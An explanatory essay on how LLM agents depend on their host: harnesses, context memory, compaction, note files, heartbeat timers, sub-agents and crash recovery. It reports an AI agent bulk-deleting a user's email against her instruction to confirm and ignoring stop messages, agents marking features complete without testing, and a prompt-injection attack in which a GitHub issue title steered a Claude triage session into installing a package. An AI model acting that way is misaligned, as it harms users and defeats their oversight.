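# Whether LLM agents maintain themselves or depend on a host

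## What runs when a language-model agent runs?

A language-model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work through a task in several steps. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as "find out why this test fails and fix it". The system opens files, runs commands, reads the results and continues until it has an answer or something stops it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software, are well-known examples.

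A language-model agent consists of several programs that take turns running, often on several computers. The model generates text. Another program, the harness, calls the model, carries out the actions requested in the text and calls the model again. Both need machines, electricity, paid accounts and people to maintain them. The host is everything outside the model that must be in place for the agent to run, including the harness. Living things feed and repair themselves. To find out whether any agent does something comparable, one first has to know what each part does.

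### Weights, tokens and the forward pass

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, many billions of them in a large model. The file does nothing until a machine computes with it. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of how OpenAI's coding agent works, Bolin (2026) explains that software first turns the text of every request into a list of token numbers.

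One forward pass takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, through the weights and ends with a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(xₙ₊₁ = i | x₁, …, xₙ) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The left side is the probability that token i comes next, given the text so far. The sum on the right runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, T, is a setting outside the weights, and a low T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The test" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "fails" with a score of 2, "passes" with 1 and "is" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the probability of "fails" rises to about 0.87.

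The forward pass outputs only a list of probabilities. Inference software draws one token from the list, adds it to the end of the text and starts another pass on the longer text. This decoding loop continues until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit. A reply of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) write the whole call as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the context and y is the output. The function leaves out the individual passes, which are hidden from the harness.

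In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key is used to work out how much the token matters to each later token, and the value holds the information that later tokens draw from it. Later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the inference software stores them in a key-value cache, and each new pass has to process only the newest token. In a model with 80 layers whose keys and values have 1,024 numbers each, at two bytes per number, the cache takes up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 4,000 tokens. Losing the cache causes only a delay while the software recomputes it from the same weights and text.

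Running an agent doesn't change the model's weights, because a forward pass multiplies by them and never writes to them. Changing them requires a separate program, the trainer. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, describes a trainer as software that runs many agent episodes, scores the results and uses the scores to update the weights. An agent that has just fixed one bug therefore starts on the next with the same weights. It can still behave differently, because the same frozen model adapts to the instructions, examples and documents in its context, as Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. The adaptation is lost when that text is removed. Developers can also train a later version of the model on records of past runs, but somebody has to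 set up that job and pay for it.

### The agent loop

A model call answers once and stops. To get from there to an agent, the harness puts the call inside a loop. The loop fits into about ten lines, here with a note on which part executes each:

```
 1  context = instructions + tool_list + task     # harness
 2  calls = 0                                     # harness
 3  while calls < limit:                          # harness
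 4      reply = model(context)                    # model
 5      calls = calls + 1                         # harness
 6      context = context + reply                 # harness
 7      if reply has no tool request:             # harness
 8          return reply                          # harness
 9      result = run(reply.tool_request)          # harness
10      context = context + result                # harness
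11  return "limit reached"                        # harness
```

A tool is an action the model can request, such as running a shell command or reading a file. The tool list is text that describes the available tools and the format for requesting them. The model runs only in line 4, where the harness sends a request and inference software, often in another company's data centre, runs the decoding loop. This loop runs inside the agent loop, and neither is part of the model's weights.

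Working harnesses have the same basic structure. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven of them. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It checks its limits, calls the model, runs each command in the reply, appends the output to a list of messages, and repeats. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a fuller, six-phase loop that checks after each tool result whether the context has grown too long. If it has, the harness performs compaction, replacing the context with a shorter summary before the next call.

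When a model replies without requesting a tool, whether the run ends depends on the harness. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, can reject such a reply and start another round if the run has changed code files without producing fresh evidence that the code works. It also ends the loop after 90 rounds by default, and Google's Gemini CLI has a default limit of 100 turns. Pi, a deliberately small harness, has no limit and continues for as long as the replies contain tool requests. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi's documentation presents the missing limit as a design choice.

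### One bug, two calls

In the earlier example of the failing test, the harness combines its instructions, the tool list and the user's task into a 3,000-token prompt and sends it to the inference software. The software processes the prompt, fills the key-value cache and then samples a 100-token reply one token at a time. The reply contains a request to use the shell tool with a command that starts the test. In Codex, such a request is a small structured record with the tool's name, its arguments and a reference number that the harness uses to match the result to the request.

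So far nothing has happened on the user's computer. Without a harness, the request is only text, and the command would not run until a person copied it into a terminal. Guo and colleagues separate proposing an action from executing it for this reason. In their scheme, the model proposes an action, and the harness checks the proposal, executes or rejects it, and reports the result.

Here the harness accepts the request, runs the test and captures 900 tokens of output, including an error message and a line number. It appends the request and the output to the context and calls the model a second time, with 3,000 + 100 + 900 = 4,000 tokens of input. The model may then request an edit to the faulty line, and the harness includes the result of that edit in a third call. The run continues until the model replies without a request. Some tools run outside the harness, such as the web search in Codex,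 which OpenAI's own service provides.

The first call did not change the weights, so anything the second call builds on must be in those 4,000 tokens. Codex resends the entire conversation with each request. OpenAI's interface has an option that would avoid some of this resending, but Bolin explains that Codex doesn't use it, mainly so that each request stands alone and OpenAI need not store customers' data. The continuity between calls comes from a list of messages kept in the harness.

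Each call resends the earlier context, so if every round adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call reads 52,000 tokens and the fifty calls together read 1,375,000. Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated computation, because the service can reuse earlier work when a new context begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. In the example, the second call needs new computation for at most its last 1,000 tokens. A bug in an early version of Codex broke this exact match by listing some tools in an inconsistent order, which made the cached work useless even though the list meant the same as before.

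### What counts as a harness

According to Barbaste and colleagues, the phrase "harness engineering" came into circulation in February 2026, and writers have since defined the harness in different ways. Barbaste and colleagues define it most broadly, as everything except the model. Anthropic uses the word in much the same way in the documentation of its coding agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, makes a similar division with an older term, saying that an agent system consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

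Hugging Face notes the broad usage and then offers a narrower one. Scaffolding is what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness is the layer that calls the model, handles its requests and determines when to stop. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) drop this distinction. They argue that scaffolding and harness cannot stay separate for long because a running harness keeps reassembling the instructions and tool descriptions. They define the harness as the software layer between the model and its environment. It includes sandboxes, which limit what an agent's actions can reach, and rules about which actions need a person's approval. It excludes the weights, the training data and whatever the agent is working on, such as the code under repair.

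*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) instead defines a harness by its purpose. A language model continues text, and everything it does depends on its context, so a harness is an external system that gives it the right context at every step. This definition fits search tools and stored notes well, but it fits other components poorly, such as the limits on processor time, memory and disk space that the same work lists as part of a harness. These limits protect the machine regardless of what the model reads, and calling them context management would make the term broad enough to cover anything.

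The most exacting proposal comes from de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, who names four elements and holds that each is necessary and that the four together are sufficient. He argues by taking them away one at a time:

- Without an agent loop, the system answers once and stops.
- Without a tool interface, the model can neither perceive its environment nor alter it.
- Without context management, observations and outputs pile up in the context window and the quality of the replies declines.
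- Without control mechanisms, the system acts, but nobody can contain it or tell whether it did what its final message claims.

De Macedo adds a threshold to most of these. The tool interface has to let the model change something, not just read. Decisions about the context have to depend on what the text contains, not only on its length. A control mechanism has to work whether or not the model cooperates, so a cap on the number of tool calls qualifies but a log that only records what happened does not. The test excludes code completion in an editor, which has no loop, and fixed pipelines, which run the same steps in every case.

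The case for requiring the loop and the tools is hard to dispute, because without them the pseudocode is reduced to a single question and its answer. The case for requiring context management is weaker. Mini-SWE-Agent keeps every message and relies on the size of the model's context window, so it and the eleven lines above seem to fall short of de Macedo's threshold. Yet Barbaste and colleagues, who adopt the core of his definition, count Mini-SWE-Agent as a harness. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models at different dates, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest that a loop that selects no context can do useful work, at least while the task fits into the window. Context management then looks like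 a requirement only for long tasks, which is a weaker claim than de Macedo's.

The harness has a large effect on what the agent achieves. Gertler and colleagues cite a controlled comparison on 169 software tasks in which a package of changes to the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. Their paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, but this is weaker evidence because the difference is between one and six solutions on 50 tasks, and the two set-ups may not have used equal amounts of computing. Developers now train some models together with a particular harness, so the model is not wholly independent of the harness.

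None of these definitions of the harness includes the electricity supply. Barbaste and colleagues divide "everything except the model" into seven subsystems, all of them software. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the state of a task, which the harness keeps between calls, from the internal state of a call, which belongs to the service that computes it. An agent with an excellent harness still stops when that service refuses its requests or when the machine running the harness loses power. "Host" therefore needs to be the wider term, covering the harness, the inference service, the machines, the accounts and the people who maintain them.

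### From the weights to the operator

Asking who makes, runs and can stop each layer of an agent helps to tell the layers apart. One company may make several layers, as Anthropic does by training Claude and writing Claude Code. Someone who downloads an open model can run everything from the inference software upwards at home. More people can usually stop an agent than can make one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can interrupt the loop at any point, without access to the weights or the servers that run the model. The table shows the usual arrangement. The operator in its last row is the person or organisation that runs the agent.

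| Layer | Who makes it | Who runs it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, with a trainer | Nobody: the file is inert until inference software loads it | Whoever holds a copy, by withdrawing or deleting that copy |
| Inference service (forward passes, decoding loop, key-value cache) | The model's developer, a cloud company or an open-source project | The service provider, or the operator on its own machines | The provider, for all requests or for one account; the harness, by cancelling a request |
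| Harness (agent loop, context, limits) | A software company or open-source programmers, partly with code that agents write | The operator, on a personal computer or a rented server | The user, by interrupting; the operator, by ending the process; the harness's own limits |
| Tools and sandbox | The harness's developers and outside suppliers | The harness, the operating system or an outside service | The operator, by withdrawing permission; the supplier, by closing the service |
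| Orchestrator, which starts and assigns several agents (optional) | A software company or the operator | The operator | The operator |
| Machines and accounts | Hardware makers, cloud companies and other suppliers | The operator or a cloud company | The owner of the machine; the company that holds the account, for instance when bills go unpaid |
| Operator | No one: a person, or an organisation that people have founded | Itself, with its staff | Itself; courts and public authorities; in practice also a lack of money |

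## How does an agent carry memory from one model call to the next?

An agent can carry memory from one model call to the next only as text in the next call's context. Running the agent doesn't change the model's weights, and the key-value cache only saves the inference software from repeating work. The harness assembles the context before every call. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the user's message makes up only a small part of what Claude receives. The rest includes the system prompt (fixed instructions), skills (guides to particular kinds of work), project files and saved memories.

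Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, point out that "memory" can mean a checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of skills. These work differently, and some last only until the context window is full, while others last for years.

### Resending the transcript

The shortest-lived form of memory is the list of messages from the failing-test example, which the harness resends with each call. The harness appends every request and every result, so nobody selects what to keep. The list sits in the working memory of the machine that runs the harness, usually with a copy on disk, called the session, from which the harness can continue the run. The list is complete as long as it fits into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call.

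Replies tend to get worse before the context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as context rot, in which the model recalls information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Part of the explanation is that a transformer relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from 10 billion to 40 billion. Training texts also tend to be much shorter than a full window, so the model gets less training on connections between distant tokens. The decline is gradual and varies between models, but it means a fact can be in the transcript and still have no effect on the reply.

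### Compaction

Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, the run starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and task, and every step adds 4,000. The window is then full after 45 steps. The crudest remedy is to cut off whatever doesn't fit. Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent assigns searches to other agents, has a cut-off at 200,000 tokens. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's methods, describes how the lead agent saves its plan outside the context so that the plan isn't lost at the cut-off.

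Compaction instead keeps a summary that the model writes. Suppose the new context holds the original 20,000 tokens and a 10,000-token summary. This leaves 170,000 tokens, enough for 42 more steps, so the next compaction comes after step 87. Each later compaction makes room for another 42 steps. A real harness has to compact somewhat earlier, because the old window needs room for the summary as the model writes it.

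Summarizing 180,000 tokens of history in 10,000 loses detail. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out redundant tool output. The harness then adds the five files the agent opened most recently. Developers set the rules for what to keep, and the model applies them when it writes the summary.

Selecting what to keep is difficult because nobody yet knows what the later steps will need. Suppose step 12 showed that a test fails only when another test has run before it. If the summary reduces this to "test fixed" and the failure comes back at step 60, the agent has to rediscover the connection. Anthropic's engineers warn about this sort of loss and advise developers to start with a summary prompt that captures everything relevant, and only then trim it.

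The risk also grows with the number of compactions. In the example, a run of 1,000 steps needs 23 of them. Unless something brings the old text back, a fact from the first window reaches the end only if every summary includes it. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the fact, independently of the others, the chance of it reaching the end would be 0.95²³, or about 31%. Real summaries aren't independent, because a fact that one summary lists as an open problem will probably reappear in the next, so the true figure could be much higher.

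A less drastic method removes only old tool results. If 3,000 of the 4,000 tokens in each step are tool output, clearing all 45 results reduces the context from 200,000 to 65,000 tokens and makes room for 33 more steps. The model's own text stays, and the agent can usually run a command again if it needs the output. A harness can also keep the bulk of a search's output out of the main context by giving the search to a sub-agent with its own context window. Anthropic's engineers describe sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

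### Note files

Notes saved to files outlast the context window, and often the session too. The model outputs a request to write text to a file, and the harness carries it out. The file then stays on the operator's disk or in a provider's storage until it is retrieved in a later call. Some harnesses clear the context completely and restart from the saved files. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

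The model chooses what to write, although usually at someone's prompting. Anthropic offers developers a ready-made instruction for Claude to save its progress before the context window refreshes. The model can also structure the notes on its own. Anthropic's engineers gave a version of Claude that played Pokémon no guidance on how to organise its notes, but it still drew maps of the regions it had explored, recorded which attacks worked against which opponents and kept count of its training over more than a thousand steps. After each reset it read the notes and continued the same training.

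Anything the model doesn't write down is missing from later sessions, unless the operator has kept the transcript and something searches it. False notes are a more awkward problem because they last as long as true ones and look the same when the model reads them in the next session.

### Retrieval from a database

A large collection of notes won't fit into the context. At 200 tokens each, 10,000 notes come to 2 million tokens, ten times the window in the example. A common solution uses a separate model to turn every note into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The software does the same with the current request and compares the request q with each note d:

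sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The harness might copy the five highest-scoring notes into the context, using 1,000 tokens.

Here a formula picks five notes, and developers choose both the formula and the number. The other notes stay in the database but don't affect the reply. The formula may rank an outdated note first and leave out a relevant one in sixth place because its wording is unfamiliar. Some products also automate what goes into the store. *State & Memory Management*, a guide to such tools, lists Mem0, which extracts facts about users from their conversations, and Zep, which addresses the problem of outdated entries by tracking how facts change over time.

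Claude Code mostly searches files as it works instead of relying on an index of this kind. Its context contains file names and paths, and the model requests searches and file reads when a task calls for them. The results are up to date because they come straight from the files, but searching at run time is slower than using a prebuilt index, and a poorly guided agent can fill its context window with the results of unproductive searches.

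### Files that the harness loads at every start

The most dependable memory is a file that the harness puts into the context at the start of every session, whether or not the task needs it. In Claude Code this file is CLAUDE.md, which typically describes a project and its pitfalls. It stays in use until someone edits or deletes it. Users originally wrote the file themselves and could add a line with a shortcut key. By July 2026 Claude was saving memories automatically, so the model was choosing some of what to remember, which users had previously done.

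Little disappears from such a file, but it takes up space in every call. In the worked example, each additional 4,000 tokens at the start leaves the agent room for one fewer step. Instructions from different places can also contradict each other. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both an instruction to write suitable documentation and an instruction not to write comments. They later removed over 80% of the system prompt for the newest models and measured no loss on their coding evaluations.

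Shared files need further protection once several agents can write to them. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved from plain text files loaded at the start of a session to stores with version histories, permissions and controls for simultaneous changes. All of this is part of the harness or the company's platform.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

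Software projects often need more than one context window, and compaction alone was not enough for Anthropic's agents to complete them. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported how Claude Opus 4.5 failed when it ran in a loop with compaction and only a brief prompt, such as a request to build a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through. In the next session, it found a half-built feature without documentation, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would look at the existing features and declare the job finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

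Anthropic's remedy was to split the work between one initialising session and many coding sessions. The initialising session has its own prompt and prepares the project:

- It writes a list of features, more than 200 for the copy of claude.ai. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing it and a field called "passes", which starts as false. A later session can then see how much is missing, which works against declaring victory early.
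- It creates a progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, in which every session records what it did. This spares the next session the guesswork.
- It puts the code under version control with Git, a program that stores successive states of a project. The history shows what changed, and a session can go back to a working state after a bad edit.
- It writes a script that starts the application, so that later sessions don't have to work out how to run it.

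The agent starts every coding session by reading the progress file and the Git history. It then works on one feature, which makes it less likely to run out of context halfway, and must leave the code clean enough for another developer to build on. To deal with the untested features, Anthropic gave the agent browser tools so that it could click through the application as a user would.

ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* credits this arrangement with producing production-quality web applications. But when Anthropic returned to the subject in March 2026, it reported that the agent still went off course over time on more complex tasks. The harness gives later sessions a reliable account of the project, but this doesn't by itself prevent bad decisions about the next step.

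### Two tests of agent memory

*The components of agent memory*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reports experiments on how Claude uses memory across sessions. Much of the work concerns "dreaming", a process that rereads old transcripts and notes between sessions, corrects mistakes and reorganises what is worth keeping. It is named by analogy with the way sleep consolidates human memories. Dreaming runs as a scheduled job, which Anthropic had introduced for its hosted agents in May. According to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*, developers set how often it runs and whether its changes take effect immediately or only after a person has reviewed them.

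*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude models played Pokémon Red, a game where players collect eight badges on the way to the end. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, objects and characters indiscriminately. It produced 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, spent more and more of its effort searching them, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 maintained nine files of plans, strategies and rules it had checked, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game.

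The shorter notes don't account for the whole difference, because the newer models are also better at playing. A single episode from the same game is more informative about memory. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and kept following the note, so it repeatedly fell into the same trap. The dreaming process compared the note with the original transcript, found the error and rewrote the entry. Claude then got through that part of the game. The correction depended on a complete record that the harness had kept, because nothing in the note showed that it was wrong.

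The other experiment compared two ways for Claude Opus 5 to find information in a company's 350,000 documents. They total about 420 million tokens, 2,100 times the 200,000-token window. In one condition the model could only search the documents. In the other it could also use a wiki, a set of linked pages that an earlier process had compiled from them. A Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that on 25 questions the answers met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and 53% without it.

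This comparison is better evidence about memory than the Pokémon scores because the model stayed the same. But if all questions carry equal weight, a difference of eight percentage points on 25 questions equals two complete answers, which is too small to rule out chance. The wiki brought no clear benefit on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, and building and maintaining it took extra computation. Both experiments are also Anthropic's tests of its own models. They make it plausible that organised notes help when an answer is spread over many documents, but they aren't evidence that storing more is better in general.

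### Is the memory the agent's own?

Note files could reasonably be called the agent's own memory, since the model writes much of the text, sometimes chooses how to organise it, and behaves differently in later sessions because of it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's abilities, the infrastructure the harness provides, and the things an agent creates during a run, such as tests and small programs that store its progress. By that division, the agent creates the content of a note file, while the memory system that holds it is infrastructure.

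The harness, however, stores the file, provides the tool for opening it, and includes a line in the context mentioning that the file exists. If the harness left out that line, nothing in the weights would indicate that notes from last week exist. The operator can also edit or delete the file between calls.

One could reply that people also rely on notebooks, and we still consider their memories their own. Anthropic's engineers similarly compare an agent's files to the filing systems, inboxes and bookmarks that people use instead of memorising everything. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down addresses and looks them up the way others consult their memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) cites this tradition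 but adopts only the practical point that designers choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, and that this choice affects how well the system works.

The comparison with Otto's notebook holds for what the notes do. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a shopping list, which replaces the difficult task of recalling the items with the easier one of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. A note file does the same for a model. Someone else can tamper with the file, but that doesn't weaken the comparison much, because someone could also tear a page out of Otto's notebook.

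The comparison between an agent's notes and Otto's notebook fails when the notes are taken away. Otto is badly handicapped without his notebook, but he still has decades of memories, which his body maintains without anyone's help. Without the text that the harness supplies, a model has general knowledge from training but nothing from the run. Reading also changes a person's brain, so Otto may remember some of an entry after he closes the notebook. A model's weights don't change when it processes a note, so the harness has to supply the note again in the next call.

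Anthropic's comparison for its November 2025 harness is more accurate. It likens the setup to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The team's handover log belongs to the project, and whoever is on duty can use it. Similarly, another model could read `claude-progress.txt` and continue the work, or two sessions could read it at the same time. The file is part of the agent's memory if "agent" means the model together with its harness. It isn't the model's own in any stronger sense, because the host stores what the model writes and controls when that text returns to the model's context.

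### Learning in the weights

A memory in the weights would be different, since nobody would have to put it back into the context. Creating one takes the trainer, whose simplest step changes the weights w according to

w_new = w − η ∇L(w; D)

where D is a set of records, for instance from the agent's past runs, and L measures how badly the model does on them. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step in the opposite direction.

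Claude's memory features don't change the model's weights. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), an account of Anthropic's experiments by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that Anthropic's definition of agent memory excludes weight changes, compaction, and whatever the model picks up within one conversation. Dreaming also changes only stored text.

Whether an agent that improves only through stored text has learned depends on the standard. The highest level of Fan and Lan's scale requires experience to change how a system later selects or controls its actions, so storing text isn't enough by itself. A log that no later call reads clearly falls short. Weights aren't part of the definition, though, so a note that Claude has checked and then follows may come close to meeting it.

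Some deployed agents may be retrained on their own experience. A provider can train on records of customers' sessions and release the new weights under the same product name, and outsiders may not learn how often this happens. The provider still selects the records, runs the training and decides which version to release. The agent produces data that can be used to train its successor, but it has no control over whether anyone uses that data.

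## What starts an agent, keeps it running and supplies its compute?

The weights and saved notes do nothing until a program sends the model a request, so every run starts with an event outside the model. That event is often a message from a user, but it can also be a timer running out, an email arriving, or another agent handing over a task.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, supports all of these triggers. OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends a scheduled job for a report at nine every morning, a plugin for reacting to new email, and a webhook (a web address that other programs can call) for letting an outside service start the agent.

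Anyone who can cause an event that triggers an agent can start that agent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up a Claude session to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Any GitHub user could start the session by opening a report. On 28 January 2026, an attacker opened one whose title contained an instruction to install a package. By exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got the package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

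### What ends a run

A run normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, but a developer can also set it to stop after a certain number of rounds or once it has cost a certain amount in dollars. Neither limit applies by default. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude fixes failing tests in three rounds, and a limit of two would have stopped the run before the edit.

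OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default time limit of 48 hours, but the limit applies to each attempt with a model. If the first model runs out of time, the harness can switch to a fallback model with a fresh 48 hours, so a run with two fallbacks could last six days. The clock also pauses while the agent waits for a person's approval. To catch broken connections, OpenClaw stops waiting for a cloud model that sends nothing for 120 seconds, or a self-hosted model that sends nothing for 300 seconds.

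All of these rules count rounds, dollars or seconds, and none measures whether further work is worth the time or money it would take. Fan and Lan list this among the open problems in agent design. They found systems that estimate their own uncertainty and systems that manage computing resources, but none in their collection combined the two to decide when to interrupt or stop a run.

A person can also stop a run from outside. Ending the harness process is more reliable than messaging the model to stop, which works only if the model processes the message and complies. In February 2026, OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security, her messages ordering it to stop had no effect. She had to rush to the computer it was running on. OpenClaw's documentation now lists a stop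 command for the chat, which the harness carries out.

Stopping a run doesn't usually destroy it. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, keeps the message history usable when a run exhausts its budget, so the operator can raise the budget and continue from the same point.

### One wake-up in OpenClaw

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, first under the names ClawdBot and Moltbot, and became popular partly because it acts without waiting for a message. It can do this because a program called the gateway runs continuously in the background on the user's computer or a rented server. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway per machine that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services. The gateway also contains the scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run "inside the Gateway process, not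 inside the model", and none start while the gateway is down.

One of these jobs is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. *Heartbeat* and OpenClaw's description of its agent loop together show what happens during a wake-up. Suppose the owner has stored a short checklist with the line "anything urgent in inboxes?", and an airline has just cancelled the owner's flight.

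1. At 10:00 the scheduler finds that the heartbeat is due.
2. The gateway checks whether to run it at all. It skips the wake-up outside the hours the owner has set, when the agent is busy with other work, when it has no address for the owner, or when the checklist exists but is blank. In these cases it makes no model call.
3. The gateway assembles the context from the usual system prompt, the history of the main conversation and a new user message. This message contains the heartbeat prompt and the checklist. The prompt tells the model to follow the checklist, not to revive old tasks from earlier chats, and to answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention.
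4. The gateway selects the model and the account credentials, and sends the context to the inference service.
5. The model requests a search of the inbox. The gateway checks the form of the request, runs the search, appends the airline's email to the context and calls the model again.
6. The model writes an alert about the flight. Had it found nothing, it would have returned the code, and the gateway would have discarded the reply.
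7. The gateway sends the alert to the owner's private chat. The next heartbeat is due at 10:30.

A timer sent the model a user message, which it received as it would in an ordinary conversation. To the owner, the agent seems to have noticed the email and written on its own initiative. OpenClaw's own chat windows strengthen this impression by hiding heartbeat prompts from the displayed history, although the stored transcript can still contain them. Hermes's timer similarly inserts an ordinary user message whenever the conversation is idle and the interval has passed, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

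How much initiative the agent shows depends heavily on its heartbeat prompt. In May 2026 OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page described the default prompt as intentionally broad, with nudges to review unfinished tasks and occasionally check on the user during the day. In August the developers removed an experiment in which OpenClaw extracted follow-up tasks from conversations and raised them at later heartbeats. Users now have to schedule reminders explicitly. By October the developers described the default prompt as intentionally narrow, and left proactive behaviour for users to switch on.

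The agent has some influence over when it runs and what it does then. During a heartbeat, the model can replace the checklist for future wake-ups, and it can use a tool to create or change scheduled jobs. But if OpenClaw's gateway stops, the agent doesn't run again until something outside it restarts the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway (daemon) runbook* (2025) assigns this job to a supervisor, a separate program that restarts the gateway after a fatal error. The schedule survives the restart because it is stored in a database on disk.

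OpenClaw can close a session that has been idle for too long. It measures idle time from the last real message, so the heartbeat timer doesn't keep a session alive.

### Starting and retiring sub-agents

An agent can also start other agents. In OpenClaw, the model calls a tool with a description of the task, and the gateway creates a sub-agent with its own session. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* (May 2026 version), the new session starts without the parent's history unless the parent requests a copy. The parent can keep working or end its turn and wait. Waiting requires no model calls, because the gateway wakes the parent with a new message when the sub-agent reports its result.

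By default, a sub-agent can't start other sub-agents. If the operator allows one more level, a first-level sub-agent becomes an orchestrator that divides its task among workers, collects their results and reports to the main agent. Each agent can have up to five active children, so the main agent could have five orchestrators with 25 workers between them. By default, only eight of these 30 sub-agents can run at the same time, and the others wait.

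A sub-agent ends when it finishes its task, reaches a time limit or receives a stop command. OpenClaw sets no time limit for sub-agents by default, but stopping an orchestrator also stops its workers. An hour after a sub-agent's session finishes, the gateway archives it by renaming the transcript, which stays on disk. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code harness also limits spending. Sub-agents' spending counts towards the whole run's budget, and once that is used up, the harness starts no new sub-agents and stops those still working in the background.

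In orchestration, a model can write the instructions that start another model's run. The gateway still has to accept the first model's request, and the sub-agent has only the tools and permissions that the operator's settings allow.

### Recovering a run with Managed Agents

A long run that depends on a background program on one computer is easily lost. Anthropic had this problem with Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. At first, Anthropic put the session, the harness and the sandbox in one container, an isolated environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to diagnose stuck runs, because a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a failed container all looked the same from outside.

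Anthropic then separated the three parts. The session became a log stored outside both the harness and the sandbox, to which the harness adds an entry for every event. The harness treats the sandbox, which holds the files the agent works on, as just another tool. Each part can now fail without taking the others with it:

| What fails | How the run continues | What may be missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
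| Sandbox | The harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error. If Claude tries again, the platform builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe. | Files that existed only in the old sandbox |
| Harness | The platform starts a new harness, which reads the session log and resumes from the last event. | Anything that happened after the last entry in the log |
| Session log | A new run can start from whatever files remain, but it has no record of the old one. | The history of the run |

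Setting up a new sandbox can include copying a project from Git, which restores everything the agent had already pushed there but not edits that existed only in the old sandbox. An agent that works for three hours before pushing can therefore lose three hours of code, even though its session log is intact.

A harness crash can leave a more awkward gap in the log. Suppose the agent sends an email and the harness crashes before recording the result. The new harness finds the request in the log but can't tell whether the email went out, so it risks either sending a duplicate or leaving the email unsent. OpenClaw has the same problem with its heartbeat alerts and advises users to check whether an uncertain message arrived before resending it.

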